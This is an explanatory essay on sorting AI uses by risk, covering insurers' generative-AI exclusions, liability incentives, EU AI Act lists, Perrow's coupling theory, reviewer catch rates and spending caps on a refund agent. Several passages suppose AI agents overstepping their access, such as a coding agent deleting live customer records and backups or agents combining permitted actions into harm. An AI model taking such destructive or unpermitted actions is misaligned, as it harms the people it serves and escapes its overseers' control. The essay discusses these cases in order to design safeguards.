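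Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). The broadest stops a company's general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

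Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which includes any data-trained model that can create "content or responses". This definition sorts uses by technology, regardless of how severe their errors could be. A florist who uses a chatbot to write greeting cards and a clinic that uses one to advise patients could have the same exclusion, though only the clinic would be at much risk of a large uninsured claim.

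The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion, meant for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. It excludes claims over almost any use or development of AI, as well as claims over a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

Nobody knows how much AI cover insurers have withdrawn. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to using them. But Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted the forms he helped write. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge more instead. Older policies that don't mention AI may still pay. Jones Day (2026) says cyber and property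 insurance may cover business interruption caused by an AI failure.

Past claims are a poor guide for insurers setting prices. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but the largest categories were patents and copyright. About 10% were for "personal injury", which in that study meant harms such as privacy violations. An insurer might learn little from these cases about how often a chatbot contributes to a death.

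Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than expected. Armilla's example was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Because the trigger is average accuracy, a chatbot that stayed at 95% but occasionally gave fatal advice might never set it off. A buyer would need to check whether the policy also covers a single severe error.

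### What liability can deter

If a company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to prevent severe errors even if no regulator has thought of them. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $1 million a year, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would halve the risk. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the safeguard would save it $500,000 a year on average, more than twice what it costs.

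But suppose the company owns only $20 million. It can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year, and halving the risk saves it $10,000. The safeguard now looks like a waste of money. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The problem is worst for rare, severe errors, because a company can pay for small mistakes but may go bankrupt long before it has paid for a very large one.

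Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. If an insurer had to cover the full $1 billion, it could offer a discount of up to about $500,000 a year for the safeguard, and the company would install it. A policy with a limit of $100 million would justify a discount of only about $50,000, which is too little to persuade the company. The insurer would also have to check that the safeguard worked, because a company with full cover has less reason to care whether it does.

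The new exclusions may make a rich company more careful, because without cover it has to pay for its own severe errors. A poor company that loses its cover has little more incentive to be careful, and its victims may get nothing.

Character.AI's bankruptcy could leave little for anyone who wins a claim later, because the two planned sales may not raise much more than the company already owes. The assets for sale included users' private chats. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale in November because it had no safeguards for those users.

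Liability is also a weak deterrent when victims can't discover what harmed them, like tenants whose landlords followed a chatbot's advice.

### The case for and against fixed lists

A fixed legal list avoids some of these problems because it applies before anyone gets hurt. A company can learn its duties before it builds anything, and an inspector can check whether the company has kept records and run tests, without having to measure how often a rare failure occurs. A list also takes the decision away from people who profit from a low-risk classification. Shazeer compared companions with comic books, and a company choosing its own category would probably have chosen entertainment.

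But lists are slow to write and to change. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of its high-risk rules won't apply until 2028. Late technical standards are part of the reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026. A company that wants to comply early still has to guess some of the detailed requirements.

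Lists can also be too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly delayed the requirements without fixing this. If she is right, the delay is a problem even for people who want strict rules, because companies have to prepare for requirements that may change again.

For severe errors, the more serious weakness is that a list may not reflect how people really use a product. The AI Act partly addresses this because, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of its provider. That rule would apply to an employer who turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, but not when teenagers start treating a homework assistant as a therapist, because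 no company has repurposed anything.

Lawmakers can make lists harder to escape by basing exemptions on what a product can do. California's exemption for games depends on what a chatbot can discuss, which a regulator can test quickly. New York's exemption for assistants depends partly on how they are marketed, and a company can change that without changing the product.

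## Should the sorting be done by domain, by task or by single action?

The task is the best unit for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and the single action is the best unit for limiting what the system can do once deployed. A domain such as medicine or coding is too broad for either purpose. A clinic may use AI both to book appointments and to renew prescriptions, and a coding agent may both redesign a web page and delete a database. Autonomy matters too, but how much depends on how many errors the human reviewer catches.

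| Unit | What it is good for | What it costs to apply | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain, such as medicine | A quick first check, and deciding which experts and regulators to involve | Very little, since most products have an obvious domain | A coding agent deletes a company's data, although most coding errors are easy to fix |
| Task, such as renewing prescriptions | Deciding whether to deploy and what to test | Hours or days of listing possible failures, repeated when the task changes | An agent that only had to remove duplicate records deletes them all |
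| Degree of autonomy | Deciding how much human review to pay for | Measuring how many errors the reviewers catch | A reviewer approves a dangerous draft |
| Single action, such as sending a payment | Setting permissions and limits | Engineers have to classify every action that the system's tools allow | Several harmless actions add up to a harmful one |

### Why cautious domains adopt AI slowly

One argument for sorting by domain is that people in some domains are already cautious about severe errors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on Rabanser and colleagues' paper, describe this caution in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, and they expect its effects to take decades to spread as people and organisations adapt.

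Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. The researchers think safety is a major reason, because testers struggle to foresee how a complex model will behave in use. Their example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so its test results partly depended on doctors having already started treatment.

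Safety also slows learning from experience. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman after a few hours of playing against itself. Developing self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, partly because regulators enforce caution.

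The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters. A hospital may take years to choose a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT whenever they like. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

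Neither figure measures how often people used AI or how much they relied on it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up at most 3.5% of work hours. Still, the criticism is a serious problem for sorting by domain, because a hospital's careful purchasing rules don't cover chatbots the hospital didn't buy.

Other critics reject the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike past technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework but says it holds only if AI develops without a discontinuity. A hospital needs to know which tasks its staff already use AI for, whichever side is right about the pace.

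### Loose and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow sorted whole industries by two properties that make accidents more likely, tight coupling and complexity. In *Accidents, Normal*, he calls a system tightly coupled if its steps must follow a fixed order without delay and there is little slack, so that one failure quickly causes others. In a loosely coupled system, people can wait, change the order or find a substitute. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody expected. A dam is simple but tightly coupled. Universities are complex, but they are loosely coupled because someone else can teach an absent teacher's class.

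Perrow was most worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, four failures combined and more than half of the reactor's core melted. Three of the four had happened before, and operators could have handled any of them alone. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are rare but inevitable in these systems. He wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems, scale them back or redesign them with looser coupling.

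The distinction is useful for AI. Someone has time to notice a mistake when an AI system writes an email and leaves it in a drafts folder, but not when one agent approves an invoice and another pays it immediately.

But coupling varies a lot within a domain. According to AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, an American health agency's summary of Perrow's book, many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

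*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow's chart of industries doesn't match their accident records. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put mining in a safer group, although it has always been dangerous. Perrow's partial answer is that mining accidents usually come from the failure of a single part, while his theory is about combinations of failures. But he conceded in his book that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the chart circular.

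Leveson and colleagues make the more useful point that coupling depends on how engineers design a particular system. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited handovers between sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Engineers don't always choose loose coupling because it often makes a system less efficient.

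AI developers face the same trade-off. If a company holds large payments for 24 hours, someone has time to cancel a wrong one, but the suppliers owed those payments wait an extra day.

### What a human reviewer is worth

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. They base this rule on the difference between automation, in which the agent's output is the final action, and augmentation, in which a person reviews the output before it takes effect. They call this person a "reliability backstop" and say that, with one in place, an inconsistent suggestion is "merely annoying, not dangerous". In their view, this human review is how coding assistants became so popular despite their mistakes.

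That is a reasonable description of common errors that a reviewer can easily see. It is much less convincing for rare, severe errors, which reviewers often miss. A company can work out how much a reviewer should relax the requirement. If L is the highest acceptable rate of severe errors after review, and c is the share of them that the reviewer catches, the AI system can make severe errors at a rate of up to

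L / (1 − c)

Suppose the company will accept one severe error in 100,000 outputs. If the reviewer catches 90% of severe errors, the AI system can make one severe error in 10,000 outputs, ten times as many as it could without review. If the reviewer catches 40%, the system can make only one in 60,000, less than twice as many as without review. A company that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate should hold the system to the same standard as an autonomous one.

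In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise AI safety work more broadly for leaving operators and users to control the risk, because this also makes them responsible for the failures. For example, a reviewer who has two minutes to check a contract is easy to blame for a missed clause.

Autonomy is also a poor guide to how much harm an error could do. An agent that sorts copies of holiday photos can safely work alone, while a program that suggests chemotherapy doses can cause a death even if a doctor approves each dose. Autonomy can also change during a job, for example when a programmer gets tired of approving commands and turns the approvals off.

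Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting the agent's authority as if it were "an untrusted service account", meaning a login for software that nobody trusts. This is better than relying on a reviewer, because the restrictions still apply when the reviewer makes a mistake.

### Limits on single actions

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle its refunds. The shop pays about 1,000 refunds a day, worth $40 each on average, from an account that holds $2 million. It could limit the agent in six steps:

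1. List every action that the agent's tools allow, including those it doesn't need for refunds, and note which ones the shop could undo.
2. Give the agent read-only access wherever possible. It needs to read orders, but not to change or delete them. It should also see only the order in question, because a leaked address can do harm too.
3. Set spending caps in ordinary software that the agent can't change. No refund can exceed the price of the order, and the daily total can't exceed $60,000.
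4. Require a person's confirmation before irreversible steps, such as refunds over $500. The person should see the original order as well as the agent's summary. Some steps can be made reversible instead, for example by moving records to a recycle bin rather than deleting them.
5. Release the agent in stages. It handles 1% of refunds at first, then 10%, then all of them, and staff check a sample before each increase.
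6. Stop the agent automatically if refunds exceed $10,000 in an hour, and send new requests to staff until someone finds the cause.

Stock exchanges use the last kind of limit. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

These limits can greatly reduce the worst possible loss without making the agent any more accurate. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, a fault makes the agent issue refunds until the account is empty. Without limits, the shop loses $2 million on that day, or an average of $2,000 a day over the long run. With the daily cap alone, the same fault costs at most $60,000, which is 97% less, or an average of at most $60 a day.

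If returns double after Christmas, the cap will delay $20,000 of genuine refunds a day. It also limits only how fast the shop can lose money. A fault that added $15,000 of false refunds a day, spread evenly, would stay under both the daily and hourly limits and cost $450,000 in a month, so the shop would still need to audit its refunds.

Limits on single actions work badly when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI to trick an employee into revealing a password. The AI might collect public information about the employee and write a persuasive email, both of which could be part of ordinary marketing. Pan and colleagues recommend adding a monitor that compares the whole sequence of actions with the task the agent was given. They also recommend checking important actions against the original permission when agents pass work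 to each other, because a summary of that permission may be wrong.

AI agents can cause harm in combination without any criminal intent or malfunction. Suppose one of a shop's agents closes the accounts of customers who ignore two warnings, and another cuts costs by sending fewer messages. Both agents follow their rules, and customers lose their accounts without receiving a warning. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified.

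They also describe how Boeing argued that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX, pilots weren't told about key differences, and fatal crashes followed. A shop that copied its refund agent's limits to an agent that pays suppliers could make a similar mistake.

Action limits also do little to make a companion chatbot safer, because its only action is to reply and no simple rule can identify every dangerous reply.

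### Sorting six tasks

Brooker's two measures, the frequency and seriousness of mistakes, are quick to apply but leave out whether anyone can notice a mistake in time or undo it. A fuller procedure has six questions:

1. What is the worst plausible harm from one error or fault?
2. How many occasions for error are there in a year?
3. Would someone notice the error before it did harm?
4. Could anyone undo the harm?
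5. How many people could the same fault reach?
6. What would people lose if nobody deployed the system?

The table ranks tasks by their worst possible harm, with the most severe first. If two tasks tie, the one whose errors are harder to notice and undo comes first. If they still tie, the one in which a single fault could reach more people comes first. Every estimate is illustrative.

| Rank and task | Worst plausible harm | Exposure per year | Detectability | Reversibility | Correlation: reach of one fault | Cost of not deploying |
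|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companion chat, open to all ages | Encourages a user to die | 5 billion replies | Low | None | 1 million users | Some users are lonelier |
| 2. Renewing routine prescriptions | A patient dies from a drug that has become unsafe | 300,000 renewals | Low | None | 5,000 patients on one drug | Some patients run out of pills |
| 3. Driving taxis | A crash kills someone | 50 million miles | Low | None | 500 cars | Human drivers may cause more crashes |
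| 4. Answering a shop's customers, with no access to their records | False promises cost the shop $200,000 | 1.2 million answers | Fair, since customers complain | High, with refunds | 10,000 customers | Customers wait longer |
| 5. Summarising staff meetings | A wrong deadline loses a $50,000 contract | 20,000 meetings | Fair, since staff were there | Partial | One meeting | Staff write their own notes |
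| 6. Redesigning a shop's web pages in a separate copy | A broken page loses $5,000 in sales | 10,000 changes | High, with tests and review | High | One shop | The redesign takes longer |

The acceptable error rate depends on exposure. To keep deaths from wrong renewals to about one a year, the prescription system could make a fatal error in at most one of every 300,000 renewals. By the rule of three, doctors would have to review 900,000 renewals without finding such an error to support the claim that the system meets this target. The same target for the companion chatbot would require 15 billion test replies, far more than anyone could check. Its maker would have to reduce the danger in other ways, such as restricting who can use it and connecting users in crisis to a person.

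The web redesign is much easier to test. If the shop can tolerate one broken page a month, about one change in 800 can go wrong, and 2,500 test changes without a failure would be enough to support a failure rate that low.

A task can rank high and still be a reasonable use of AI. Driving ranks third, but the case for deploying a well-tested self-driving taxi is strong because human drivers kill people too. The benefits of companion chat are harder to compare with its worst harm. The ranking also depends on who names each task's worst harm, so two people should make the estimates separately and use the worse of their answers.

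A task's rank can change when its permissions change. Suppose the shop gives its coding agent a password for the live database so it can test the new pages with real orders.

| | In a separate copy | With access to the live database |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | A broken page loses $5,000 in sales | The shop loses all its customer records, at a cost of $1 million |
| Detectability | High, with tests and review | Low, because a deletion takes seconds |
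| Reversibility | High | None, if the agent can also delete the backups |
| Rank | 6 | 4 |

The agent is still redesigning web pages, just as accurately as before, but it now ranks above the customer service chatbot and just below the three tasks that can kill people. If the shop limited the password to read-only access, the agent could no longer delete anything, though it could still leak customers' data. Using test orders with invented customers would remove that danger too, and the task would return to sixth place.

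A task can also become deadly when different people use the same software. If nurses started using the meeting summariser for shift handovers, it could leave out a patient's allergy and the patient could die. The task would move from fifth place to fourth, above the customer service chatbot, but it would stay below the other three tasks that can kill people, because one fault would affect only one handover.
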